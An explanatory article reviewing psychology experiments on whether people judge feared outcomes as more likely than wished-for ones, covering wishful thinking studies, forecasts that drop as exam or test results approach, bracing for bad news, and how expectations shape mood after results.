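# When feared outcomes are judged more likely than wished-for ones

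## What it means for fear to change a probability

Wishful thinking is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it to happen. Most people assume it happens, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the early 1950s. In some experiments, people do the opposite. They lower their forecasts as a result comes near, or give a severe outcome higher odds than a mild one on the same evidence. The direction matters whenever people forecast something they care about, such as an exam mark, a medical test result or a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, because anyone who doubts the forecast can attribute it to the forecaster's hopes or fears. To judge that explanation, we need to know what the feeling changed.

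### Probability and utility

A subjective probability is how likely a person believes an event to be, from 0 to 100%. Utility is how good or bad the event would be for that person. In standard decision theory, a person calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and adding the products. The person then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

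Calculating an expected loss only works if the person judges the probability and the size of the loss separately. Suppose a homeowner puts the chance of a fire this year at 1%, and a fire would cost her $100,000. Her expected loss is $1,000. Now suppose the thought of the fire frightens her so much that she raises her estimate to 2%, though she has learned nothing new about her wiring. Her expected loss doubles to $2,000 because she has counted the badness of the fire twice, once correctly in the $100,000 and again in the extra percentage point. She can be cautious without thinking a fire more likely, either by buying generous insurance or by counting the misery of losing her home as a loss beyond its price.

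*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review of the experiments, describes an exception for outcomes that people can influence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so her desire is a real reason to expect a win. Likewise, a person afraid of burglars buys better locks and may then reasonably expect fewer burglaries. Researchers who want to rule out this effect therefore use outcomes that participants cannot influence, such as card draws, other people's contests or the stock market.

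### Changing the value and keeping the evidence

Fear's effect on a probability can be defined by asking three groups of people to estimate the chance of the same event from the same evidence. The event would be good for one group, bad for another and of no consequence to the third. Their average estimates are p(good), p(bad) and p(neutral). Wishful thinking raises p(good) above p(neutral). In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) also count it as a desirability effect when p(bad) falls below p(neutral). In fearful thinking, dread raises p(bad) above p(neutral). When only two outcomes are possible and a person wants one and dreads the other, the estimates look the same whether desire makes the person less optimistic or fear makes them more pessimistic.

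Everyday evidence seldom meets this standard. Krizan and Windschitl recount that before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Hope may have produced this difference, but what voters know about a candidate can also shape both their preferences and their expectations, and some voters come to prefer whoever seems likely to win. The same alternative explanations apply to fear. Reading a great deal about a disease may lead someone both to dread it and to think it common, so a correlation between her dread and her estimate would not show that one caused the other.

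A mistaken probability is not enough to show that a fear or wish changed it. People may underestimate their risk of an illness only because nobody told them what makes a person vulnerable to it.

Even a laboratory manipulation can change more than how desirable an outcome is. In one set of experiments, Ditto and colleagues had students test themselves for a fictitious enzyme and described the same likely result as either good or bad news. Students rated the result less likely when it was bad news, which looks like wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl object that most students already think of themselves as healthy, so the bad news was also more surprising. Small cash prizes avoid this problem, but it is unclear whether a dollar or two can produce feelings anything like those people have about illness or disaster. Most of the experiments below used similar sums.

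### Three senses of "too pessimistic"

A student sits an exam and expects a mark of 80. Weeks later, on the morning the results come out, she expects 72. She gets 75. Was she too pessimistic?

She became 8 marks more pessimistic than in her earlier forecast. If she lowered it to soften a possible disappointment, psychologists call this bracing. Compared with her actual mark, her first forecast was 5 marks too high and her forecast on the last morning was 3 marks too low, so her prediction errors (outcome minus forecast) were −5 and +3. The more pessimistic forecast was therefore more accurate. If she had scored 70, she would have lowered her forecast by the same 8 marks and still have been too optimistic. One student's mark can't show whether a forecast was biased, because luck affects any exam result. Detecting bias requires the average error over many students.

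In the sense that matters for fearful thinking, fear changes a probability when a person judges a feared event more likely than a neutral or wished-for one on equal evidence. The student's three numbers don't show whether this happened. One could test for it by showing her coursework to strangers and asking how likely she is to score below 70, when some of them lose $50 if she does and the others neither gain nor lose. If those who could lose money say 30% and the others say 20%, then p(bad) is above p(neutral), a pattern called the severity effect.

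That still does not show that feared outcomes are judged more likely than wished-for ones. A further test would add strangers who *win* $50 if she scores below 70. If they also say 30%, having a stake raised the estimate whether people stood to win or lose. If they say 40%, hope raised it more than fear did. Fear in particular looks responsible only if they say about 20% or less. An experiment that compares only a severe outcome with a neutral one cannot distinguish these cases. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) describes a proposal by Joachim Vosgerau that good and bad outcomes both seem more likely than neutral ones because people mistake their excitement about the stake for a sign that the event is coming.

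### Belief, reported forecast and prediction

A reported forecast, the number a person gives, may differ from the probability the person believes, and an experimenter can observe only the report. A fan who privately gives her team a 60% chance may say 40% because she feels that saying more would tempt fate. In 1954 Rotter raised the opposite concern about the early card experiments, that a participant who has no need to keep expectations apart from wishes may simply state the wish.

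A yes/no prediction can differ even more from the probability a person has in mind. In principle, someone who gives an event a 30% chance should predict that it will not happen. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, cite a study of petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chance of success below 30%.

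This gap explains much of the classic evidence for wishful thinking. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) gave 15 students 30 decks of ten cards each. Every deck had two kinds of card, and the students knew how many there were of each. If the experimenter drew a card of the critical kind, the student gained a dollar, lost a dollar or got nothing, depending on the deck but not on the student's prediction. A correct prediction earned 25 cents. A computer announced the payoffs and recorded the predictions, so the experimenter knew neither and could not hint at an answer.

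The researchers then replaced the cards with trivia questions that had two possible answers, and based the same payouts on which answer was true. The table gives the share of trials on which participants chose the critical card or answer, except in the last row, which gives the average probability that the trivia participants assigned to the critical answer.

| Task in Windschitl and colleagues | Would gain $1 | No payoff | Would lose $1 |
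|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 68.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Cards, repeated with new students | 66.7% | 54.0% | 40.7% |
| Trivia | 57.9% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| Trivia with two equally plausible answers | 48.3% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| Trivia, stated probability | 51.8% | 49.6% | 51.8% |

The effect is large with cards, but it is the opposite of what fearful thinking would produce, since students predicted the card that carried a loss least often. With ordinary trivia the differences were not statistically significant. They reappeared when the questions were so hard that nobody could have a view, such as which of two unfamiliar people invented the lava lamp. Windschitl and colleagues conclude that desire mostly affects guesses. People pick the answer they would like when they have no reason to choose another, but they follow their knowledge if it favors one answer even slightly. The stated probabilities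 did not change with the payoffs, though this is a weak test because participants gave them at the end of the session, on a form that no longer listed the payoffs. A further experiment in the series asked for likelihoods in the card game itself, and Krizan and Windschitl's 2009 article summarizes the finding by saying that the bias usually disappears.

People in card games are told the probability, so it may be unsurprising that they repeat it. Park and colleagues therefore moved to real contests. They showed 269 students the closing minutes of a college basketball game and stopped the film with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. They had promised each student a candy bar if the team assigned to that student by coin toss won. Some students were asked which team would win, and the others which team was *more likely* to win. Logically these are the same question, but 75.4% of the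 first group picked their own team, against 48.9% of the second, which is close to the 50% expected without bias.

In a second contest, an endurance race, the corresponding figures were 82.4% and 67.6%, so asking about likelihood reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Park and colleagues don't know why the two contests differed. They suggest one possible reason, which is that they had told the race viewers in advance that a forecast was coming, and this may have affected how those viewers watched. The difference between the question types came almost entirely from people assigned to the runner who was behind. Of these people, 82.3% named him when asked who would win, compared with 44.2% when asked who was more likely to win.

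People can also judge the same probability differently in words than in numbers. In a 1996 experiment that Krizan and Windschitl describe, participants imagined rolling a die on which a six would win or lose them money. Their numerical estimates were the same either way, but on a verbal scale they rated the six as less likely when it meant winning. This pessimistic effect was small, and it appeared only where the answer left room for interpretation.

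### How strong the evidence for wishful thinking is

Anyone who claims that fear raises probabilities might seem to be arguing against a well-established opposite. The opposite is much weaker than its reputation.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu ran seven experiments to test whether desire changes judged probability. In four of them, participants saw a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance that a random draw would produce a given colour. They gave no higher estimates when the colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two of these experiments, estimates were higher when the colour would lose them money, by 0.45 and 0.63 standard deviations according to Krizan and Windschitl's calculations. Krizan and Windschitl call these effects weak, although 0.5 is a medium effect on the scale they use. Two further experiments told stories about rivals, such as firms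 bidding for a contract, and made one rival more attractive. Readers did not think the attractive rival was more likely to win, and a slight effect appeared only when the experimenters promised them a prize if a particular rival won. In the last experiment, participants judged whether the Dow Jones index would move more than 20 points in a week. One prize depended on the outcome and another on accuracy, and desire again made no difference.

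Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments available by 2007. For yes/no predictions in games of chance (12 samples, 841 people), the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable as when it was undesirable. For probability and confidence judgments in such games (9 samples, 286 people), the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.12. For probability judgments about less artificial events (5 samples, 409 people), the average difference was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. The individual results ranged from 1.30 in a dart-throwing contest between teams to −0.21 in a trivia contest. Park and colleagues, writing later, still call the experimental results "decidedly mixed".

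An average effect near zero could mean that desire doesn't change people's probability estimates, or that it raises some people's estimates and lowers others'. Krizan and Windschitl take the second possibility seriously. They list nine mechanisms by which desire might affect a forecast, and five of them can lower the estimated probability of the desired outcome. These five include bracing and the influence of negative information, which may have more influence when a person has something to lose.

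Their trivia contest illustrates another cause, which is where people focus their attention. Participants earned more if a teammate beat an opponent. They were too optimistic about the teammate on easy subjects such as fast-food chains and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music, apparently because they thought about what the teammate knew and neglected that the opponent would find the same subjects easy or hard. On the hard subjects, wanting the teammate to win made a win seem less likely, and fear isn't needed to explain this. Pessimism about a wished-for outcome is therefore poor evidence of fear, even in an experiment that varies only the outcome's value.

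All of this concerns people judging the evidence in front of them. Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire, when it has any effect, influences which evidence comes to mind and doesn't change how probable people judge an outcome to be on a given body of evidence. If dread works similarly, most of its effect would occur before anyone is asked for a probability. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of political preferences, which influence what newspaper a person subscribes to and so, over years, what she expects of elections and wars. Almost all the experiments they reviewed measured only immediate effects.

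## Expectations that fall as results approach

A student who has handed in an exam can no longer change her mark, and she usually learns nothing more about it until the teacher returns the exam. If she still lowers her forecast in the last few minutes before then, new evidence is probably not the reason. Psychologists have reported drops of this kind since at least 1972. How much of the drop is due to fear is harder to determine, because people tend to forecast too high when the result is far off and often have good reasons to lower their forecasts later.

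### Exam marks and starting salaries

Most later work builds on a 1996 paper by Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez, who asked students at four different times to predict their score on a class exam. *Forsaking Optimism*, a 2006 review by Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, describes the results as follows.

| When students made the forecast | Average forecast compared with the actual score |
|---|---|
| A month before the exam | Too high |
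| The day of the exam, after taking it | About right |
| 50 minutes before getting the exams back | About right |
| While the professor called out names and returned the exams | Too low |

The first drop has an ordinary explanation, since the students had seen the questions by the second forecast. The last drop came in those 50 minutes when they learned nothing new about their answers, yet they lowered their forecasts significantly, to below the scores they later received. Such drops also seem common. When Shepperd, Grace and colleagues (2005), in *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*, asked 136 undergraduates whether they had ever lowered a grade forecast as the professor returned the exams, only 30 said they never had.

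The exam study has no neutral comparison group, so it can't show fearful thinking, only that forecasts became too low just before the news.

In a salary study from the same 1996 paper, sophomores, juniors and seniors estimated the starting salary of their first full-time job at the beginning of the spring term and again at the end, two weeks before the seniors graduated. Only the seniors lowered their estimates. According to the University of Florida's press release about the research, *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996), the drop came from seniors who were looking for work, while those who weren't looking stayed optimistic.

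The drop in seniors' salary forecasts is weaker evidence than the exam. Seniors looking for work go to interviews and hear what their friends have been offered, so they know things about salaries that sophomores don't. Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd (2006), in *Is Optimism Always Best?*, accept that this information explains part of the drop. They also describe the seniors as moving from optimism to realism, so nothing here suggests that the forecasts ended up too low.

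### Expecting news soon

To separate the effect of an approaching result from the effect of new information, researchers can give everyone the same information and tell only some of them that a result is coming. Taylor and Shepperd did this in 1998 with an invented medical condition called TAA deficiency. They told students that 20% of students test positive for it and asked each one how likely he or she was to test positive. Some students believed they would take the test and others believed they would not.

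According to Carroll and colleagues, when the condition had severe consequences, only the students who expected a test gave estimates significantly above 20%. Their estimates rose further over time, while the other students' estimates stayed the same. When the consequences were mild, even students waiting for a result stayed optimistic.

The students who weren't going to take the test had as much reason to dread the severe condition as those who were. Dreading the disease was therefore not enough to raise the estimate; students also had to expect to find out whether they had it. However, the untested students were answering a hypothetical question about a test result, and they may simply have repeated the 20%.

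Shepperd, Grace and colleagues obtained a similar result with a real test. Students spent 12 minutes on 40 verbal analogies, which the experimenter described as a measure of intelligence, and were told that their scores would arrive by mail in three days. The experimenter then told some of them that the scores would be ready before they left, and brought in sealed envelopes that supposedly contained them. Every student then predicted their own score. For a part of the experiment about anxiety, the experimenters had also told half of the 101 students that a cup of coffee would make them jittery. Among the other half, students who expected to wait three days overestimated their scores, while those with an envelope in front of them did not. The experimenters had assigned the waits at random, so the two groups had, on average, the same grounds for their predictions.

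The effect of timing is harder to interpret when people have yet to perform. In Nisan's 1972 experiment, participants predicted lower scores on an anagram test that was about to start than on one four weeks away, but four weeks also leaves time to practise. Expecting quick feedback can even change the performance itself. In a class experiment reported by Time magazine, students who were told they would get their marks late were more likely to predict very high marks, which they seldom earned. The students with the earliest feedback finished in the 60th percentile on average and those with the latest in the 40th, while 230 classmates who took no part averaged the 50th. Lower forecasts went with better work, so looking only at the gap between forecast and mark would exaggerate how much the forecasts had changed.

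### A bill or a refund

The same outcome can be more serious for one person than for another, and Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000) used this difference to study severity in *Bracing for Loss*. They told 78 psychology students that the registrar had made an error in the autumn fees of 25% of the student body. Some students read that those affected would receive a $78 bill in three weeks, and others read that those affected would receive a $78 refund. Each student estimated their own probability of being affected and answered five questions about how tight their budget was.

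This design comes close to the three-group test for fearful thinking, with the stated 25% in place of the neutral group's estimate. Students gave a refund about a 25% chance whether or not they were short of money. Those who were short of money gave a bill a higher chance than those who weren't. A refund should also matter more to students who are short of money, so if having any stake in an event made it seem more likely, they should have given the refund a higher chance too.

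The experiment gives stronger evidence that poorer and richer students made different estimates than that poorer students overestimated their chance of getting a bill. Shepperd and colleagues compared the poorer students' estimates with the actual chance of 25%, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

Two further experiments repeated the version with the bill. In the second, which had 140 students, some rated their own chance of a bill and others rated a friend's. Among needy students, 13 of the 16 who rated themselves gave a figure above 25%, compared with 8 of the 16 who rated a friend. Another group first wrote about either an unexpected financial loss or some other disappointment, to see whether memories of lost money were raising the estimates. The table shows the average estimates from this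 group and from the third experiment, which had 35 students.

| Average estimated chance of a bill (stated rate 25%) | Not needy | Needy |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, after recalling a financial loss | 36.3% | 41.6% |
| Second experiment, after recalling another disappointment | 33.7% | 54.1% |
| Third experiment | 20.3% | 39.0% |

Recalling a financial loss did not raise the estimates, so the researchers could rule that out. A real overpayment at the same university is a more troublesome explanation. About two months before the second experiment, the university overpaid several hundred students on financial aid and then took the money back without warning, which the student newspaper covered widely. Shepperd and colleagues think this is why estimates were high in almost every group. They call the students who weren't needy "realistic" throughout, but in this experiment those students'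 estimates averaged about 35%, and a larger sample might well have shown that they were overestimating too.

The real mistake had affected only students on aid. Needy students gave higher estimates than other students did of the chance that the typical student on aid would get a bill, and if they were on aid themselves, they had some reason to. Their estimates were still higher after the researchers adjusted for answers to three questions about past trouble with university billing. But three questions can't capture everything a student knows about her dealings with the registrar, so the adjustment may have been incomplete.

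Of the 41 students who explained why they had estimated above 25%, 17 said they were bracing for bad news and 14 said the university had made mistakes on their bills before. The difference between needy and other students disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much students said they had been thinking about future money trouble and preparing themselves for a bill. But students answered those questions after giving their estimates, and someone short of money would probably report such thoughts anyway.

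In the third experiment, the researchers found no clear sign that needy students were more pessimistic in general. Needy and other students were equally convinced that they were less likely than the average student to suffer 12 misfortunes such as cancer, divorce and a mugging. But with only 35 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Financial need had a correlation of 0.23 with students' ratings of their own risk of the misfortunes, and 0.22 with their ratings, on an 11-point scale, of how likely they were to get the bill. Neither correlation was significant. Need was clearly related to expecting the bill only when students answered in percentages, where the correlation was 0.40.

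In all three experiments, each student gave one estimate, three weeks before the supposed bill. The results are therefore evidence about who gives a high estimate of a loss, not about whether that estimate rises as the loss gets closer.

### Control, self-esteem and optimism

Carroll and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to lower their forecasts in these conditions:

- they expect news soon
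- the outcome matters to them
- they can easily imagine it going badly
- they can't control the outcome or its consequences
- they have low self-esteem

The evidence about control has a flaw. In one experiment by Shepperd's group, participants learned that they had tested positive for an enzyme deficiency and had a 50% chance of developing serious medical problems. Those who also learned that medication could control the problems thought they were less likely to develop them than the others did. But effective medication is a good reason to expect fewer problems. These participants also rated the problems as less serious, so the experiment does not separate the effect of control from that of severity.

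The exam study avoids part of this difficulty. Students have some control over their mark a month before the exam and none once they have handed it in, which could help explain why they lowered their first forecast. This loss of control can't explain the last drop in their forecasts, because they already had none 50 minutes before they got their exams back.

Self-esteem affects how readily people lower a forecast. In the third study of the 1996 paper, students with low self-esteem lowered theirs more readily than students with high self-esteem when they expected to hear how they had performed. Spencer and Steele had reported in 1994 that people with low self-esteem were more likely to underestimate their test score, but only if they expected to learn it. When they did not expect feedback, people with low and high self-esteem gave similar estimates. That result is hard to explain if people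 with low self-esteem always think they have done badly.

Even the most ardent optimists lose confidence as news approaches, according to *Volatility in Expectations While Awaiting Important News* (Wilson and Sweeny, 2024), which summarizes a 2015 study by Sweeny and Falkenstein. Those optimists may still have expected to do well.

### The size and direction of the drop across studies

Sweeny and Krizan's 2013 meta-analysis, *Sobering Up*, combined 71 samples in which people stated their expectations both relatively far from receiving personal feedback and relatively close to it. Overall, expectations fell as the feedback approached. PsyBlog's *The Sobering Up Effect* gives examples. People who had taken a medical test were more optimistic four weeks before the results than a few minutes before, and people judged their own driving less favorably as a driving test came near. According to Wilson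 and Sweeny, expectations also fell in studies of waits when nobody could change the result, so the decline doesn't require a loss of control during the wait.

Bennett (2022), in *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations*, also reports that, across the studies in the meta-analysis, declines tended to be larger when waits were longer, and were larger when the stakes were low than when they were high. The second result is the opposite of what the medical test and the billing error suggest. Studies with high and low stakes probably differ in many other ways, such as how long people wait and how well they can judge their chances, so an experiment that varies severity is better evidence about its effect. Even so, the result counts somewhat against the idea that fear causes the decline, because people should be more afraid when more is at stake.

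Carroll and colleagues say their review concerns the change from one forecast to the next, not whether any forecast is too low by an outside standard. Wilson and Sweeny's study of law graduates shows how hard it can be to judge whether forecasts are too low. They followed 248 people through the four-month wait for the results of California's 2013 bar exam and asked them eight times for the probability that they had passed. The average answer was 67%. Of the 216 who later reported a result, 183 (85%) had passed. Even if everyone else had failed, the pass rate would have been about 74%, so the graduates seem to have been too pessimistic on average.

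The graduates' pessimism may have had nothing to do with fear. Only 55.8% of everyone who took that exam passed, and a graduate who didn't know that she belonged to an unusually strong group could reasonably have guessed lower than 67%. The average also covers the whole wait, so it doesn't show when the graduates were most pessimistic. Wilson and Sweeny mainly studied how often people changed their estimates, and found that those who changed them more often also worried more.

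Sweeny and colleagues noted in 2006 that all the published studies of these shifts came from researchers in Western cultures. People elsewhere may prepare for bad news differently.

### A vote on cannabis

Nearly all these studies concern a person's own grades, body or finances. A public vote is different because the outcome is shared and one voter can hardly affect it. In *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories* (2013), Sweeny and Krizan surveyed 175 Californians five times in the weeks before a vote on Proposition 19, a measure to legalize cannabis. As the vote approached, well-informed voters were likely to lower their expectations that the measure would pass.

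So expectations can fall before a collective outcome too. But the people who lowered theirs were well-informed, which also made them the most likely to have been reading the polls. Since voters did reject the measure, these people may have been forecasting well from the news. To attribute the decline to bracing, we would want evidence that supporters lowered their estimates more than equally well-informed opponents, for whom defeat was good news. The exam study is stronger on this point because students had no new information in its last 50 minutes.

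### A wait of twelve seconds

Bennett tested whether expectations fall even during a very short wait for an outcome people care about, in two online experiments with 120 people. In the first, participants saw ten cards, some of them face down, and after a 12-second wait the computer picked one at random. One color was worth 10 points and the other nothing, and participants received a dollar for every 300 points they won. Once in each wait, at a time that varied from its start to its end, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought they were to win.

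The estimates stayed flat. In Bennett's analysis, any change over the full 12 seconds was probably smaller than about 3.5 percentage points. Because an experiment can miss an effect simply by being too small, he also compared a statistical model in which the time left affected the estimates with one in which it didn't. The model without an effect of time was much more probable, at 0.94 against 0.06.

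Participants could roughly work out the correct odds from the cards, so they may have been reporting those instead of what they felt. In the second experiment, Bennett therefore replaced the slider with a choice. Once during each wait, participants could give up the gamble for a sure payment slightly below its average value. Someone who was losing hope should have become more willing to take the payment as the result approached. Participants took it 33.7% of the time, and were no more likely to take it at the end of the wait than at the beginning.

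Bennett doesn't regard this as a failed replication. His participants were gambling for pennies on a random draw, whereas most earlier studies asked people about their own performance or health. He thinks the short wait is the most likely reason for the difference, because the meta-analysis found that declines were, if anything, larger when the stakes were low. The shortest wait he knows of that showed a decline is 20 minutes, in an unpublished master's thesis. Nobody has established whether expectations fall over waits between 12 seconds and 20 minutes.

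The length of the wait may matter less than whether people ever regard the result as distant. The students with the envelopes took a test, heard that their scores had come early, and gave lower forecasts than students who thought they had days to wait, even though they hadn't waited for days themselves. In the card game the result was never more than 12 seconds away, so even the earliest estimate came at what would count as the last moment in an exam study. Constant pessimism throughout the wait would also produce a flat line, but the estimates in Bennett's first experiment stayed close to the true odds. As in the earlier card experiments, people who could see the odds mostly reported them.

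## Why people brace, and whether it helps

People who lower a forecast just before a result are bracing only if they do it so that a bad result will hurt less. A student might instead lower her predicted mark from 80 to 72 because she remembers a question she got wrong, in which case she is correcting her forecast.

### Reasons to lower a forecast

Bad news hurts more when it comes as a surprise, so people may lower their expectations to be less surprised. Some people also feel that predicting success could tempt fate, even though a prediction can't change, for example, an exam mark that has already been recorded. Shepperd and colleagues call this magical thinking and note that it appears when people have no ordinary way left to control the outcome.

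Defensive pessimism, which Norem and Cantor described in 1986, is a strategy in which a person imagines failing and uses the resulting anxiety as motivation to prepare. Sweeny and colleagues give the example of a woman who finds a lump in her breast, assumes it is cancer and therefore makes an appointment with her doctor.

The remaining explanation is that people learn more about an event as it approaches and think harder about what they already knew. Sweeny and colleagues suggest that people think about what they would like to happen when an event is distant, and about what will probably happen when it is near. People may also take their own nervousness as evidence that they did badly, an idea researchers have tested in separate experiments on arousal.

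| Explanation | When the forecast should fall | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Softening disappointment | Shortly before news that the person expects to receive | Bad news hurts less |
| Not tempting fate | At any time before the person learns the result | Stated forecasts fall, but private beliefs may not |
| Defensive pessimism | While the person can still do something useful | Better preparation |
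| Information | Whenever the person learns or recalls something relevant | More accurate forecasts, some of them higher than before |

Defensive pessimism can't easily explain why students lower their forecasts while the professor is handing back the exams. They can no longer improve their marks, though they might be preparing for the consequences of a bad one. Even before an event, pessimists don't always prepare better. *Optimistic Expectations Have Benefits for Effort and Emotion With Little Cost* followed 1,061 college students approaching their first exam and 182 medical students waiting to be matched with a hospital, and found that optimistic students made better efforts. Defensive pessimism may still work for the people who use it, since nobody claims that everyone uses it.

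New information explains some drops in people's forecasts, such as when students lower their grade estimates after seeing the exam questions. It seems to explain forecasts that end up too low less well, though people can also overreact to information. *Grade prediction in the middle east* compares students' estimates before and after they sat an exam. Weak students, who had been too optimistic, lowered their estimates, the weakest most of all. Good students had been reasonably accurate but became too pessimistic. Taking the exam seems to have been enough to make the good students underestimate their grades.

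Students with the same information gave lower forecasts when they thought their scores were about to arrive, which is better evidence that new information isn't the only reason forecasts fall. A fear of tempting fate could explain the difference.

Shepperd and colleagues also asked the undergraduates who had lowered a grade forecast at the last minute why they did it. Of the 96 who gave a usable reason, 37% said they wanted to avoid disappointment and 26% mentioned anxiety, nervousness or insecurity. Another 11% had learned something new, 10% had doubts, 10% were second-guessing themselves and 5% were correcting their earlier overconfidence. These reasons account for 99% of the answers, so almost nobody mentioned a jinx. But the students may have been embarrassed to admit to superstition, and they were recalling motives they might not have understood at the time.

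A person who fears tempting fate only has to avoid *saying* that she will do well. Staying quiet wouldn't soften a disappointment, because disappointment depends on what she believed. If people lower their forecasts to protect their feelings and this works, they should feel better when bad news arrives than people who don't.

### A simple theory of disappointment

Decision affect theory (Mellers, Schwartz, Ho and Ritov, 1997) explains why bracing might work. According to the theory, people's feelings about an outcome depend on its value and on how it compares with what might have happened instead. Shepperd and McNulty (2002), in *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes*, describe one of the original gambling experiments. People who got nothing were elated if they had just avoided losing $56.70 and disappointed if they had just missed winning that amount.

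What a person expected is one such comparison. In a simplified form of the theory:

feeling = value of the outcome + c × (outcome − expectation)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and c is how much each point of it matters to the person.

In an example with invented numbers, a student scores 60 and loses 0.5 units of happiness for each point she falls short of her expectation. She loses 10 units if she expected 80 but only 2.5 if she expected 65, so the lower expectation leaves her 7.5 units happier when she sees her mark.

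But low hopes are unpleasant to live with. Suppose they make her 1.5 units worse off each day. Five days would cancel the whole 7.5, so bracing helps only if she starts less than five days before the result. If she starts one day before, she is 6 units better off than if she had stayed hopeful. If she starts three weeks before, she is 24 units worse off.

Lower expectations also help if the mark is good, provided that each point above her expectation adds 0.5 units. With a mark of 85, she gains 2.5 units if she expected 80 and 10 if she expected 65, a difference of 7.5 again. In this simple version, pessimism helps by the same amount whatever the result, so in the last few seconds she should expect the lowest mark she can make herself believe.

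Some psychologists had reason to think that pessimism would spoil good news. According to consistency theories, people dislike being wrong, so even a good surprise is unpleasant. In a 1963 experiment by Carlsmith and Aronson, people rated a sweet liquid as less sweet when they had expected a bitter one than when they had expected a sweet one. But as Shepperd and McNulty point out, participants lost a dollar for each wrong guess, so every surprise in that experiment was bad news.

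### How people feel after the news

Shepperd and McNulty tested the two theories against each other. They asked 53 students how happy a fictional student would be with his exam grade, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for getting an A was 6.8 if he had expected a C and 5.7 if he had expected an A. For getting a C, it was 3.5 if he had expected a C and 1.9 if he had expected an A. Another 24 students ranked combinations of expected and actual pay raises. All of them put expecting $1,500 and receiving $1,000 last, below expecting $1,000 and receiving it.

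These answers show what people believe about disappointment, which may be why they brace, but people can be wrong about how they will feel. The third experiment measured actual feelings, again using the invented TAA enzyme deficiency, in 90 students who thought they were taking a medical test. The experimenter told some of them that a positive result was likely and others that it was unlikely, then handed out envelopes with results unrelated to the test.

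| Average mood after opening the envelope (6 to 42) | Expected good news | Expected bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| Bad news | 20.1 | 23.3 |

Students who had expected bad news felt better whichever result they got, as decision affect theory predicts. The gain was a little over 3 points, about a quarter of the almost 13-point difference between getting good news and getting bad news. The experimenter had also told students in the high-risk group that the deficiency was common among people like them. This may have made it seem less alarming, which could partly explain why they felt better when they tested positive.

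The students rated their mood as soon as they had read the result, a moment after writing down how likely they thought it was. Golub, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Anticipating One's Troubles*, suspected that the benefit depends on this timing, because people compare news with their expectations only while they still have those expectations in mind.

Across two experiments, 75 Harvard students took a personality test and were told that a psychologist would classify each of them as type A (the best), B, or C (the worst). While they waited, some students received a computer forecast giving them a 91% chance of being an A, others received one giving them a 91% chance of being a C, and the rest received no forecast. Every student was then classified as a C in the first experiment and as an A in the second. The table gives the students' average mood, from −12 to 12, five minutes before the verdict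 and two minutes after it.

| | Expected an A | No forecast | Expected a C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a bad verdict | 5.97 | 2.98 | 0.24 |
| After a bad verdict | 2.34 | −1.11 | 0.95 |
| Before a good verdict | 3.82 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
| After a good verdict | 3.90 | 4.79 | 4.70 |

Expecting a C made the wait worse, and the experiments found no significant benefit afterwards. Among students who received the bad verdict, those who had expected it felt slightly worse than those who had expected an A. With only 10 to 14 students in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a real benefit. Golub and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the harms of pessimism are easier to detect than its benefits.

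The researchers also followed 113 psychology students through a midterm exam. Three days before the scores came out, students with lower expectations felt worse (a correlation of 0.44 between expectation and mood). A day after the scores came out, their earlier expectations had no detectable relationship with their mood once the researchers adjusted for the score itself.

Sweeny and Shepperd (2010), in *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism*, reported nearly the opposite. They also studied exam scores and adjusted for actual performance. Optimistic students felt no better than pessimistic ones immediately before the results, and felt worse after learning their scores. Wise, summarizing three of Sweeny's studies for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that pessimism brought similar relief at the moment of failure to students awaiting midterm grades, law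 graduates awaiting bar results and voters awaiting the result on Proposition 19.

The difference in timing could explain much of this disagreement. Golub and colleagues questioned their exam students three days before the result and a day after it, so pessimism had time to do some harm and its benefit could have worn off. Sweeny and Shepperd questioned theirs close to the moment of the result. In the invented example, the daily harm hardly matters if the person waits until the end to become pessimistic. Sweeny and Falkenstein make this argument for what they call "well-timed pessimism", in an article by the British Psychological Society. Timing doesn't explain why Golub and colleagues found no benefit two minutes after the personality verdict, but chance might, because those groups were very small.

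In most studies of real results, researchers don't assign the expectations. This makes it misleading to look only at the correlation between mood and prediction error, the gap between the result and the forecast, as Golub and colleagues note, citing a 2006 paper by Marshall and Brown. Suppose that students' moods depend only on their marks. A high mark improves a student's mood and is also more likely to exceed the forecast. Mood will then be correlated with the prediction error even though the forecast had no influence on mood. Researchers therefore have to estimate the effects of the mark and the forecast separately.

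In the University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020), William Villano, a graduate student there, describes finding that the gap between the exam grades students expected and the grades they received predicted their mood better than the grades themselves did. If expectations had no influence on mood, the grades alone should have predicted it at least as well. So expectations probably do affect how people feel about their results, but this doesn't tell us whether lowering them on purpose helps.

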